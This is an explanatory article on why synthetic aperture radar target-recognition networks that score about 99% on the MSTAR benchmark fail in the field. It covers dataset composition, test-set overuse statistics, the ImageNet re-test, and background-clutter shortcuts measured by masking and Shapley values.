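# Why target recognition systems that score well on MSTAR and similar benchmarks fail in the field, and how to test them

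## How radar target recognition works and what MSTAR contains

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of interest in sensor data and identifies their type. The objects are usually military vehicles, ships or aircraft, and the data come from radar or from infrared or optical cameras. Armed forces want it because their aircraft and satellites collect far more imagery than people can look through. In *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997) expected the radar on a single Global Hawk drone to cover 140,000 square kilometres a day, an area about the size of North Korea. They reported that seven analysts and a supervisor typically needed half an hour to produce one target report.

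Since the 1990s, research on automatic target recognition (ATR) from radar images has relied on one public dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). Neural networks now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of its usual test images, but that score is a poor guide to their accuracy in the field. Much of the reason is how radar images form and how MSTAR's makers collected them.

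### The radar image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along its flight path into a detailed image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. The radar looks sideways from an aircraft or satellite, sends out pulses, and records the strength and delay of each echo. The delay gives the first image coordinate, range, which is the distance from the radar. The smallest separation the radar can resolve in range is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the pulse's bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in it. Masarik (2022) gives a bandwidth of about 600 MHz for the MSTAR images, which works out to 0.25 m, close to the finished images' resolution of 0.3 m.

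The second coordinate, along the flight path, is harder to get. A sharp beam needs a long antenna, and Doerry and Dickey note in *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR)?* that an airborne radar would often need one several hundred metres long. Instead, the aircraft flies that distance with a small antenna, and a computer processes the echoes as though one long antenna had received them. This works because the distance between the radar and each point on the ground changes predictably as the aircraft passes, which changes the phase of the echoes, meaning where the returning wave is in its cycle when it arrives. According to NASA's *Get to Know SAR*, the processor compensates for each point's phase history to bring its echoes into focus. Each pixel in the resulting image has an amplitude, shown as brightness, and a phase.

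A vehicle in such an image looks little like a photograph of the same vehicle. Smooth surfaces mostly reflect the pulse away from the radar and look dark. Where flat surfaces meet at right angles, the pulse bounces from one to the next and goes straight back to the antenna. Novak and colleagues show an M35 truck with a very bright spot at one corner of its cargo bed, where two walls meet the floor. A tank or truck therefore appears as a scatter of bright points. In an earlier paper, *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993) used this pattern to tell vehicles from vegetation, because a few very bright points hold much of the power returned by a vehicle, while natural ground returns power more evenly.

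The vehicle casts a shadow on the side away from the radar, where it blocks the beam and no signal comes back from the ground. In a photograph, scattered daylight lets a viewer see objects in the shade, but a radar shadow is empty, as Capella Space, a radar satellite company, points out. The shadow's outline depends on the vehicle's shape, and its length depends on the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the sensor looks. On flat ground, an object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(depression angle), so the shadow of an object 2 m high is about 7.5 m long at 15 degrees, 6.5 m at 17 degrees and 2 m at 45 degrees. The azimuth angle, the direction around a full 360-degree circle from which the sensor views the target, determines which corners face the radar and therefore where the bright points appear.

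Clutter is everything in the image other than the target and its shadow, such as grass, trees and buildings. The MSTAR radar worked at 9.6 GHz, a wavelength of about 3 cm. Radar waves scatter strongly from surface details close in size to their wavelength, so leaves and clods of earth can give bright returns. The signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR) measures how bright the target is relative to its surroundings, in decibels.

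A grainy pattern called speckle covers the whole image. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, attributes it to echoes from surfaces within the same resolution cell, which reinforce or cancel one another. Changing the angle of the incoming beam by a few degrees hardly alters the vehicle's outline but produces a substantially different speckle pattern. This difference alone can prevent software that compares images pixel by pixel from matching two views of the same vehicle.

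### From full scene to vehicle type

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard processing chain to a system that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described in 1993. The chain starts with a full scene, often covering a square kilometre or more, and discards nearly all of it.

The first step is the prescreener, a fast test that looks for pixels much brighter than the ground around them. The 1993 version compares each test cell with a ring of 80 cells some distance away from it, and flags the cell when

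(X − μ) / σ > K

Here X is the amplitude of the cell, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the amplitudes in the ring, and K is a threshold the designer picks. A gap between the cell and the ring keeps the vehicle's own bright points out of the clutter estimate. With a low K, the prescreener detects nearly every vehicle, but also many trees, rocks and fence corners.

The software then groups neighbouring flagged pixels and cuts out a chip, a small image around one candidate object. A chip covers perhaps a few hundred square metres of ground, according to *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross.

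The next step is to decide whether the chip contains a target. The 1993 system slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle over the chip until it encloses as much energy as possible, then measures the texture inside. This removes most natural clutter, but not most buildings and bridges. The last step is to identify the vehicle type. The 1993 classifier compares the chip with stored reference images of each type, 72 per type at 5-degree steps of azimuth, and picks the best match. If nothing matches well enough, it labels the chip as clutter, so this step also helps separate targets from non-targets. In current research, a neural network usually replaces the stored references.

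For their 1997 paper, Novak and colleagues ran a later version of the whole chain on 30 square kilometres of clutter and 1,528 vehicle images from the first MSTAR collection.

| After this step | Vehicles still in the running | False alarms left in 30 km² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescreener | 95% | 905 |
| Target-or-not decision | 90% | 30 |
| Classifier | 80% | 3 |

The chain cut false alarms by a factor of 300 but lost a fifth of the vehicles. Half of those losses occurred before the classifier received a chip. The remaining 80% includes vehicles that the system kept as targets but assigned the wrong type.

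Researchers use the terms for these steps inconsistently. In older papers "detection" often means the prescreener alone, while Zhou and colleagues use it for every step up to and including the decision about whether an object is a target. Some specialists reserve "classification" for broad groups such as tanks and trucks, "recognition" for types and "identification" for individual vehicles, but Dudgeon noted in 1998 that usage varied, and it still does.

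Most researchers use MSTAR to test only the last step. Every test chip has a vehicle in the middle, and the network has to choose which of ten types it is. The resulting accuracy doesn't reflect vehicles that a prescreener would have missed or trees that it would have let through, and the network usually has no option to answer "none of these". Wise and colleagues tried something closer to the full task in a problem set released in 2003. They ran a prescreener over MSTAR's 100 clutter scenes and obtained 1,160 chips that resembled targets. They then mixed these with chips of real vehicles, and the task was to decide whether each chip showed a target. Few later papers did the same.

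### What is in MSTAR

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, sponsored the MSTAR programme and released the data with the Air Force's research laboratory. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, describe the programme as an effort to advance model-based recognition, in which software predicts how a vehicle would look to the radar under assumed conditions and compares the prediction with the image. They argued that systems that match against measured images can handle only the situations in their reference data. The networks that researchers later trained on MSTAR chips also learn from measured images, so they have the same limitation, which the programme was meant to overcome.

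An airborne radar from Sandia National Laboratories made the images in two campaigns, the first in September 1995 at Redstone Arsenal near Huntsville, Alabama, and the second in November 1996 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The radar worked in X band, the frequency range around 10 GHz, and sent and received only horizontally polarized waves. Its resolution was 0.3 m, or one foot. When Novak and colleagues tested a template classifier on vehicles from the first campaign, it was right 93.9% of the time at 0.3 m but only 45.4% of the time at 1 m.

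The Redstone campaign included American M1 tanks and M2 infantry fighting vehicles, but the public release contains neither. It has ten vehicle types, nearly all of Soviet design, plus a test object called Slicy made of simple geometric shapes. The vehicles stood on open grass. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *ATRNet-STAR* that MSTAR has three grass locations but most of the public images come from one.

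In the usual experiment, researchers train a network on chips taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on chips taken at 15 degrees. The counts below are based on the inventory that Wise and colleagues published.

| Type | Description | Individual vehicles | Training chips (17°) | Test chips (15°) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2S1 | self-propelled howitzer | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| BMP2 | infantry fighting vehicle | 3 | 698 | 587 |
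| BRDM2 | armoured scout car | 1 | 298 | 274 |
| BTR60 | armoured personnel carrier | 1 | 256 | 195 |
| BTR70 | armoured personnel carrier | 1 | 233 | 196 |
| D7 | bulldozer | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| T62 | tank | 1 | 299 | 273 |
| T72 | tank | 3 | 691 | 582 |
| ZIL131 | truck | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU23/4 | self-propelled anti-aircraft gun | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| Total | | 14 | 3,671 | 3,203 |

Eight of the ten types have only one vehicle each, so a test chip of a T62 shows the same physical tank that the network trained on, from an angle two degrees lower. The training chips also cover each vehicle from all sides, at average azimuth steps of 1.2 to 1.6 degrees, so nearly every test chip has a close neighbour in the training set. The other two types, the BMP2 and T72, have three vehicles each, but this makes little difference because all six appear in both the training and test sets.

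Published totals for MSTAR differ, mostly because papers count different sets of images. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target chips, including 2,539 images of Slicy. Without Slicy, the total is 14,557, the number that Liu and colleagues give. The usual experiment uses 6,874 of these. The other 7,683 show either eight more T72s or four of the types from steeper angles. Some researchers keep only one BMP2 and one T72, which leaves 2,747 training chips and 2,425 test chips. Two papers can therefore both report "ten-class MSTAR accuracy" for different sets of images.

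### Operating conditions

An operating condition is any property of the target, sensor or environment that can change the image. Wise and colleagues sort the conditions in MSTAR into these three groups. Their target conditions are the vehicle's type, its version, the individual vehicle, its configuration (such as with or without fuel barrels or add-on armour) and its articulation, such as a turned turret or an open hatch. Dudgeon adds that a truck may be loaded or empty, with or without a canvas cover. Sensor conditions include the depression angle, resolution and amount of noise. Environmental conditions include the ground, the vegetation, and whatever stands near the vehicle or partly hides it.

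The number of images needed multiplies with each condition that varies. A coarse plan with 72 azimuth angles, four depression angles, ten configurations and five kinds of terrain requires 14,400 images of each target type, about as many as MSTAR contains for all ten of its target types combined. Nobody can collect images of every combination in advance, so a fielded system will encounter some that are missing from its training data.

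Researchers classify benchmark tests by whether the operating conditions change between training and test. Under a standard operating condition (SOC), the test images come from nearly the same conditions as the training images, and the split between 17 and 15 degrees is the standard case. Under an extended operating condition (EOC), the experimenter changes at least one operating condition between training and test. Keydel and colleagues meant their extended conditions to reflect real battlefields, and included changes of articulation and configuration, objects that partly hide the target, differences between vehicles of one type, and squint, the angle by which the radar looks forward or backward of straight sideways.

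The label "EOC" is a poor guide to a test's difficulty. Liu and colleagues report that researchers have built more than 50 different standard and extended settings out of MSTAR, from changes of angle to artificial noise. In the public data, only four vehicle types have chips at 30 and 45 degrees, so a network tested on a large change in depression angle chooses among four vehicles instead of the standard test's ten. Having fewer choices makes the extended test easier, while the change in angle makes it harder, so the two accuracies are not directly comparable.

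### ATRNet-STAR, the larger successor

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology estimate that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR. They built ATRNet-STAR to replace it. Between April 2023 and October 2024, they planned the dataset and had a contractor use a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle: cars, buses, vans, trucks and a few special-purpose vehicles. The radar used two bands, X and the higher-frequency Ku, and all four combinations of horizontal and vertical polarization. It imaged the vehicles at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, with a resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 m. The vehicles stood in five scenes, labelled city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Liu and colleagues also shifted each vehicle by a random amount from the centre of its chip to make recognition harder.

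The coverage is uneven. City and factory scenes make up three quarters of the images. Only 11 of the 40 types appear in woodland and on bare soil, and the city images are X band only. The new set contains no military vehicles, and it samples azimuth more coarsely than the old one, in steps of 5 degrees in the city and 30 degrees elsewhere.

ATRNet-STAR's advertised total of 194,324 images counts each view twice, once in slant range (distance along the radar's line of sight) and once in ground range (the same view projected onto the ground). Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found 97,375 ground-range images in the public release. Counted that way, ATRNet-STAR is nearly seven times as large as MSTAR, rather than thirteen times.

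The standard test for ATRNet-STAR divides the chips at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so both sets share the same scenes and depression angles. Shaya warns that chips of one vehicle from neighbouring azimuths are near-duplicates, which a random split can place in both sets. The standard test is therefore no stricter in this respect than the one on MSTAR. The official scene-change test instead trains a network on 19,584 chips from sandstone and bare soil and tests it on 77,791 chips from the city, the factory and the woodland.

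### Domain shift and shortcuts

That scene-change test simulates a domain shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use. For example, a network may learn vehicles on open, bare ground and then have to recognize them beside factory walls. Wise and colleagues called unrepresentative training data a fundamental problem for almost any trained classifier, and proposed that systems keep learning from human analysts' corrections after deployment.

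A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not a property of the object. If every tank in a collection stood on gravel and every truck on grass, a network could separate them by the ground alone and still score well on test images from the same collection. It would start to fail when tanks appeared on grass. MSTAR has a version of this problem in the clutter around its vehicles. The standard training and test chips share that clutter, so a high score cannot show whether a network learned to recognize the vehicles or their backgrounds.

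## How repeated use of one public test set led to overfitting

In the early 1990s, American defence laboratories were still building the shared image collections they needed to compare target recognition systems. Dan Dudgeon and Richard Lacoss surveyed the field in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition*, which opened a 1993 special issue of the Lincoln Laboratory Journal. They took the variety of competing approaches, neural networks among them, as a sign that nobody had yet found a satisfactory one. Developing and testing a system took an enormous amount of data, they wrote, because vehicles and backgrounds vary so much, and collecting it was slow and expensive. They considered it an open question how to evaluate a system with a reasonable amount of data in a reasonable time.

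Data collections were small at the time. The laboratory had 339 targets and 5 square kilometres of clutter for the system that Novak and colleagues described in the same issue of the Lincoln Laboratory Journal. MSTAR's public release has about 43 times as many target chips.

The MSTAR programme itself relied on regular independent evaluations, in which people other than the developers run the test, ideally on sequestered data (data the developers have never seen). *Evaluation of SAR ATR Algorithm Performance Sensitivity to MSTAR Extended Operating Conditions* (Mossing and Ross, 1998) reports the results of the programme's November 1997 evaluation under extended operating conditions, and cautions that even these conditions did not cover the real battlefield problem. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) sets out what the programme had learned from three years of such tests.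 Its main themes include independence and how to assess whether a system could be extended and scaled up.

Researchers outside the programme worked under looser rules. The public release gave them the training chips, the test chips and the labels for both, so they could run the standard test as often as they liked and adjust their software after each run. *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004), from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), lists 150 publications compiled by October 2003, about ten of them entered twice. Much of this work competed for the same score, though some of it dealt with image compression or shadow outlining instead of vehicle classification.

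Neural networks later brought scores close to the maximum. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compared published methods and found an average accuracy of 99.1% on the ten-class test with one BMP2 and one T72, and 96.5% on the version with three of each. Scores were this high only when the test images resembled the training images. When researchers trained on three vehicle types at a depression angle of 17 degrees and tested on the same types at 45 degrees, average accuracy was 76%.

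### The network that learned the weather

People who distrust such scores often tell a story about tanks. In a common version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network does perfectly on photographs the researchers had held back from training, then does no better than chance on a new batch. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

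The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web page that collects many versions of the story, traces it in print to 1992 and finds no original report. The versions differ on the decade, the kind of photograph and whether the tanks were photographed in sunny or cloudy weather. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called it a legend in their 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he retold it in a book the same year.

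The rumour probably began with a question from the audience. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where the speaker showed that a network could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not claim that anyone confirmed this. The talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* notes that their group's processing removed overall brightness from the images, which would have ruled out the mistake. The Army then classified the project's final reports, so the researchers could not publish results that might have ended the rumour.

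The versions also differ on what went wrong. In some, the network fails on photographs held back from the original collection. In others, it passes that test and fails only on photographs taken on another day. People call both faults overfitting, and they also use the word when a developer adjusts a system until it does well on a known test set. The distinction matters for MSTAR because these three problems differ greatly in size.

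### Memorizing the training images

A large network can memorize its training images, including their speckle, instead of learning what images of the same vehicle type have in common. It then classifies those images much more accurately than others from the same collection. This is overfitting in the standard sense, and the usual way to detect it is to test on images held back from training.

MSTAR's standard test can detect the crudest form of overfitting, which is memorizing the speckle in the training images. Speckle changes with the viewing angle, so a network that had memorized only speckle would do badly on the 15-degree chips. Networks that get 99% of those chips right have learned something that carries over from one image to the next, but it could still be a property of one particular vehicle or of the grass around that vehicle.

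### Tuning to a known test set

If a developer trains 100 versions of a network with different settings, tries each on the MSTAR test chips and publishes the best result, some of that version's lead over the others will be luck. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes this practice as common in machine learning. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf object to it in radar work, where everyone knows the test images in advance and can fine-tune a method to them.

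The effect of luck is easy to estimate. A model's score on n test images differs by chance from its true accuracy p, with a standard error of

s = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 99% accuracy and 3,203 images, s is 0.18 percentage points. Now take k models that are all equally good and whose scores vary independently. The chance that any one of them beats its true accuracy by more than t standard errors is roughly e^(−t²/2), so about k·e^(−t²/2) of the k models will do so. This number falls to one when t = √(2 ln k). The best of the k models therefore scores too high by about

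s × √(2 ln k)

With 100 models, √(2 ln 100) is 3.03 and the gain is 0.53 points, or 17 chips out of 3,203. The formula slightly overestimates the gain. For 100 normally distributed scores, the exact expected gain is 2.5 standard errors, or 0.44 points.

This estimate assumes a true accuracy of 99%, which is in doubt. If the true accuracy is lower, the standard error is larger, and so is the gain. The table shows the estimated gain in percentage points on a test of 3,203 images.

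| True accuracy | Best of 10 models | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

The best of a million models with a true accuracy of 60% would thus score less than 65%. But chips of the same vehicle resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent images, which makes the real standard error larger. If the 3,203 chips were equivalent to only about 320 independent ones, the best of 100 such models would gain about 8 points instead of 2.6. On the other hand, real models tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance and selecting the best gains less. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) makes this point.

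A developer who sees each model's score before designing the next can inflate the final score more than one who only picks the best of k models. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a theoretical result that after i models on a test set of N images, this inflation can be on the order of √(i/N). For 100 models and 3,203 images, that is 0.18, or 18 points multiplied by an unspecified constant. Inflation that large takes a deliberate attack that nobody trying to build a working vehicle classifier would use. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that happen to score above chance and combines them by vote, gradually recovering the labels from the scores.

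In ordinary use, reusing a test set has done less damage than many people expected. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited machine learning competitions on Kaggle as clear evidence of the problem, because entries often did worse on a fresh test set than on the one behind the public leaderboard. However, *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined a related problem, automated searches for the best settings, and found that excessive searching did no harm in about 60% of them. The standard MSTAR test also has ten classes, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives theoretical reasons why a test with many classes is harder to overfit than one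 with two.

There is also direct evidence from MSTAR that a developer can reach 99% without tuning on the test chips. Shaya decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on a tenth of the training chips, and used each test set only once. The network, which its designers had developed for photographs, still scored 99.1%.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set

The best way to measure this kind of tuning is to collect a new test set the same way as the old one and see how far the scores fall. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period as the original, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions.

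Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, so the sampling error was about one point, too small to explain the drop.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new ImageNet images than older models did. If tuning to the original test images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after years of such tuning. AlexNet (2012) fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, the new accuracy was about 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old images meant a gain of about 1.11 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were a little harder. When they tested the models on only the easiest photographs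 they had collected, the scores almost exactly matched the originals.

These networks lost more than ten points despite a careful attempt to copy the original conditions, which shows how sensitive they are to small changes in the data. Repeating the experiment for MSTAR would be hard because it would require the same vehicles, the same sites and a radar from the 1990s. Still, the arithmetic and the ImageNet result both suggest that tuning alone cannot explain losses of tens of points in radar recognition.

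### Testing on near-copies of the training images

Even without tuning to the test set, a score can be a poor predictor of field performance because the test images are too similar to the training images. In MSTAR's standard test, both sets show the same 14 vehicles, at depression angles two degrees apart. The only T62 among them has serial number A51, according to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's inventory. A network that had learned to recognize only that tank would get the same score as one that had learned to recognize T62s in general.

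ATRNet-STAR's standard test, SOC-40, shares this weakness because its random split can put neighbouring azimuths of one vehicle in both the training and test sets. Liu and colleagues also recorded each view in four polarizations, which count as separate images. For any test image, each of the other three polarizations has a 30% chance of landing in the test set too, so the chance that all three do is 0.3³, or 2.7%. About 97% of the test images therefore have at least one counterpart in the training set that shows the same vehicle in the same place from the same angle.

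These counterparts differ in brightness and detail, but they greatly help a network recognize the test images. In another test, Liu and colleagues trained networks only on images with horizontal polarization for both sending and receiving, then tested them on the other three polarizations of nearly the same views. The benchmark classes this as an extended operating condition, although almost every test image had a counterpart in the training set. ConvNeXt, a network originally designed for photographs, got 83.1% right in this test. It scored 96.0% on SOC-40 and 16.5% when the test vehicles stood in new scenes.

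The fall from 96.0% to 16.5% has several causes, including that the test with new scenes leaves far fewer images for training and that its factory buildings and trees partly hide some of the vehicles. To remove the difference in training data, Shaya tested a single trained network both ways. It scored 96.8% on chips held back from the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% on chips from new scenes. This gap is 74 points, compared with the half point that a developer could expect from picking the best of 100 models on MSTAR. The network's score on the held-back chips also shows that it had not just memorized individual images, although many of those chips were closely related to images in the training set.

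Keeping all images of each vehicle, or of each place, together in either the training set or the test set would remove most of these near-copies. But MSTAR cannot be split by vehicle for the eight types that have only one vehicle each.

### MSTAR as a common yardstick

Researchers have used MSTAR for 25 years without agreeing on what the test is. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard operating condition and more than 33 of the extended operating conditions. Some papers also crop the chips, from 128 pixels across to as few as 64, to remove part of the background. These choices can affect the score more than tuning does. The average scores on the two common ten-class versions, 96.5% and 99.1%, differ by 2.6 points, about five times the expected gain from picking the best of 100 models. This comparison is rough because the two averages come from different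 sets of methods. Still, an author who chooses the easier version can appear to have the better network.

Their remedy is a single fixed benchmark built from MSTAR, with one agreed way of cutting out the target and test labels hidden from outsiders. The labels would be hard to hide if the test used the public chips, because anyone with a copy of the dataset could look them up. A hidden test would need images that the programme never released, and Liu and colleagues note that some exist.

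Researchers still have good reasons to use MSTAR in the meantime. It has similar numbers of images for most types, and it includes the phase of each pixel and the viewing angles, which many later collections lack. It also lets researchers compare a new method with decades of published results. *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026) recommends it for developing and debugging models but not for judging whether they are ready for use. That seems right, because a network that gets 80% on the standard test probably has something wrong with it, but one that gets 99% may still fail on other data.

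MSTAR is harder to defend as a way to rank good networks. A network with 99.3% accuracy gets only about ten more chips right than one with 99.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the ImageNet experiment, the order of the models hardly changed on the new photographs, but these came from the same source as the old ones. When Liu and colleagues moved ten networks from the random split of ATRNet-STAR to new scenes, the order changed a great deal. ConvNeXt dropped from second place to seventh. The three best networks on the new scenes had been fifth, seventh and ninth on the random split, and even the best of them, HDANet, got only a third of the vehicles right.

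## When the background gives away the vehicle type

Most MSTAR types are represented by only one vehicle, so a type's training and test chips can show the same vehicle on the same patch of ground. If that ground looks different from the ground around the other types, a classifier can use the background to identify the type.

Radar picks up differences in flat grassland that a person would barely notice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the height, density and water content of vegetation affect how it scatters the beam. Rain between two flights could therefore give two vehicles different backgrounds even in the same field. A bump in the ground or a clump of taller grass stays in the same place beside a parked vehicle, so it can appear in many image chips of that vehicle.

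Training adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce its errors, so the network can learn to use any pixels that help separate the vehicle types, whether they show the vehicle or the grass around it. Li and colleagues tracked this in A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar chips, and found that its reliance on background clutter grew early in training.

### Which types stood at which site

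Wise and colleagues' published inventory counts the chips from the first collection, at Huntsville, separately from those from the second, at Eglin. The folder names in the public release, listed in the software repository *AConvNet pytorch*, place the BTR60 in the first collection and six other types in the second. The folders for the BMP2, BTR70 and T72 don't name a collection, but these vehicles almost certainly belong to the first too. Each has 191 to 196 chips at 15 degrees, like the BTR60, while the Eglin vehicles have 273 or 274.

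| Site | Types in the standard test | Training chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huntsville, Alabama | BMP2, BTR60, BTR70, T72 | 1,878 |
| Eglin, Florida | 2S1, BRDM2, D7, T62, ZIL131, ZSU23/4 | 1,793 |

In the standard test, all the images of a given vehicle type come from a single site. The release also includes eight T72s from Eglin, but they aren't part of the standard test. A network that could tell Alabama grass from Florida grass would therefore be able to rule out four or six of the ten types, depending on the site, from the background alone.

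Wise and colleagues guarded against part of this danger in their rules for the 2003 problem set, which forbade software to use the site, time or coordinates recorded in the image files. But they assumed that the collection was not a significant operating condition, and ignored it when they divided up the data.

A classifier that knew only the site would get at most 861 of the 3,203 standard test chips right, or 27%, by answering "BMP2" for every Huntsville chip and a single type for every Eglin chip. Networks that see only clutter do much better, so the background must also differ between vehicles at the same site. The cause could be the exact parking spot, the day, the weather or the flight path. Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain the correlation are not public. The published tables do show which types shared a site, but not where in the field each vehicle stood or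 on which day the radar imaged it.

### An early warning about identical clutter

According to Shaya, Schumacher and Rosenbach showed in *ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR* (2004) that several recognition methods scored high on MSTAR by using background clutter that was identical in the training and test images. Schumacher and Schiller made the same point in 2005. Both pairs also warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions.

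A classifier can exploit identical clutter because nearly every test chip has a close neighbour in the training set. If the vehicle hadn't moved between the two images, both chips show the same ground, and the classifier only has to match them. When only one vehicle type ever stood at a location, recognizing the location is enough to identify the type, so the classifier doesn't need to learn what the backgrounds of all T72s have in common.

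The 2004 paper also compared MSTAR with images from QinetiQ, a British defence research company. Liu and colleagues describe that dataset as less idealized than MSTAR, with off-centre vehicles and stronger background clutter. These conditions are more realistic, but the background can still reveal the vehicle type if the training and test images share the same ground.

### What networks do when part of the chip disappears

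Neural networks can use the clutter too. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 experiment in which Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone and got more than 40% of MSTAR chips right. According to Shaya, Heiligers and Huizing found, also in 2018, that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. When they gave a network only the pixels inside the vehicle's outline, it still reached 97.2%, and the shadow alone gave 77.0%.

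In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole chips, then tested it on chips with parts blacked out. The percentages correct for five of the ten vehicle types show how much the types differ.

| Visible parts | All ten types | 2S1 | T72 | BTR70 | ZSU23/4 | ZIL131 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole chip | 98 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
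| Target and clutter | 65 | 97 | 94 | 98 | 72 | 74 |
| Target and shadow | 33 | 4 | 17 | 5 | 99 | 34 |
| Shadow and clutter | 27 | 5 | 0 | 29 | 4 | 97 |
| Target only | 34 | 3 | 16 | 6 | 99 | 36 |
| Clutter only | 23 | 8 | 0 | 70 | 4 | 97 |

Overall, hiding the clutter hurt recognition nearly as much as hiding the vehicle. The network recognized 70% of BTR70s from clutter alone but only 6% from the vehicle alone, apparently using the background as a shortcut. It recognized the ZSU23/4, an anti-aircraft gun, from the vehicle alone. It also recognized 97% of ZIL131 trucks from clutter, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may default to "ZIL131" when the evidence for any class is weak, in which case the 97% says little about whether it learned the truck's background.

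The T72 result is harder to explain. The network never identified a T72 from clutter alone, so the clutter seems to contain no usable sign of one. Yet blacking out the clutter but keeping the vehicle and shadow cut accuracy from 97% to 17%. The network may have failed because it had never seen a vehicle on a black background. It may also have relied on the contrast between the vehicle and its surroundings. Either way, the fall from 98% to 33% overstates how much the clutter reveals about the vehicle type.

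Peng and colleagues' results support this reading. They replaced the clutter in test chips with either blank pixels or real grass from elsewhere in MSTAR. In all six networks they tried, the blank background hurt performance more than the grass did, by 8 to 19 percentage points.

A network can also have a legitimate reason to use pixels just outside the vehicle. Part of the radar pulse bounces between the vehicle and the ground before it returns, and these delayed echoes can land among the clutter pixels. Belloni and colleagues note that the echoes contain information about the height of the vehicle's parts. A network that uses them is relying on information from the vehicle, even though a mask would count those pixels as background.

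### Dividing the credit between target, shadow and clutter

The measured effect of hiding one region depends on which other regions are visible. Clutter raises the accuracy of Belloni and colleagues' network by 31 points when only the target is visible, but by 65 points when both the target and its shadow are visible. Li and colleagues account for this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the three regions, and the payoff is the network's score for the correct type.

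Let v(G) be the payoff when only the regions in group G are visible. The Shapley value of region i among n regions is

φ(i) = Σ [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(G with i) − v(G) ]

where the sum runs over every group G that leaves out i, and |G| is the number of regions in the group. This amounts to revealing the regions one by one in every possible order and averaging how much region i adds when its turn comes. With target T, shadow S and clutter C there are six orders, and the formula for clutter becomes

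φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(nothing)] + ⅙[v(T,C) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(S,C) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(T,S,C) − v(T,S)]

Belloni and colleagues' accuracies provide a worked example. Their network got 16% right from the shadow alone, and a wholly black chip should give about 10%, since the network would answer the same type every time. The clutter's value is then (23 − 10)/3 + (65 − 34)/6 + (27 − 16)/6 + (98 − 33)/3, which is 33 points. The same method gives 41.5 points for the target and 13.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to the full gain of 88 points, from 10% to 98%, and clutter's share is 37.5%.

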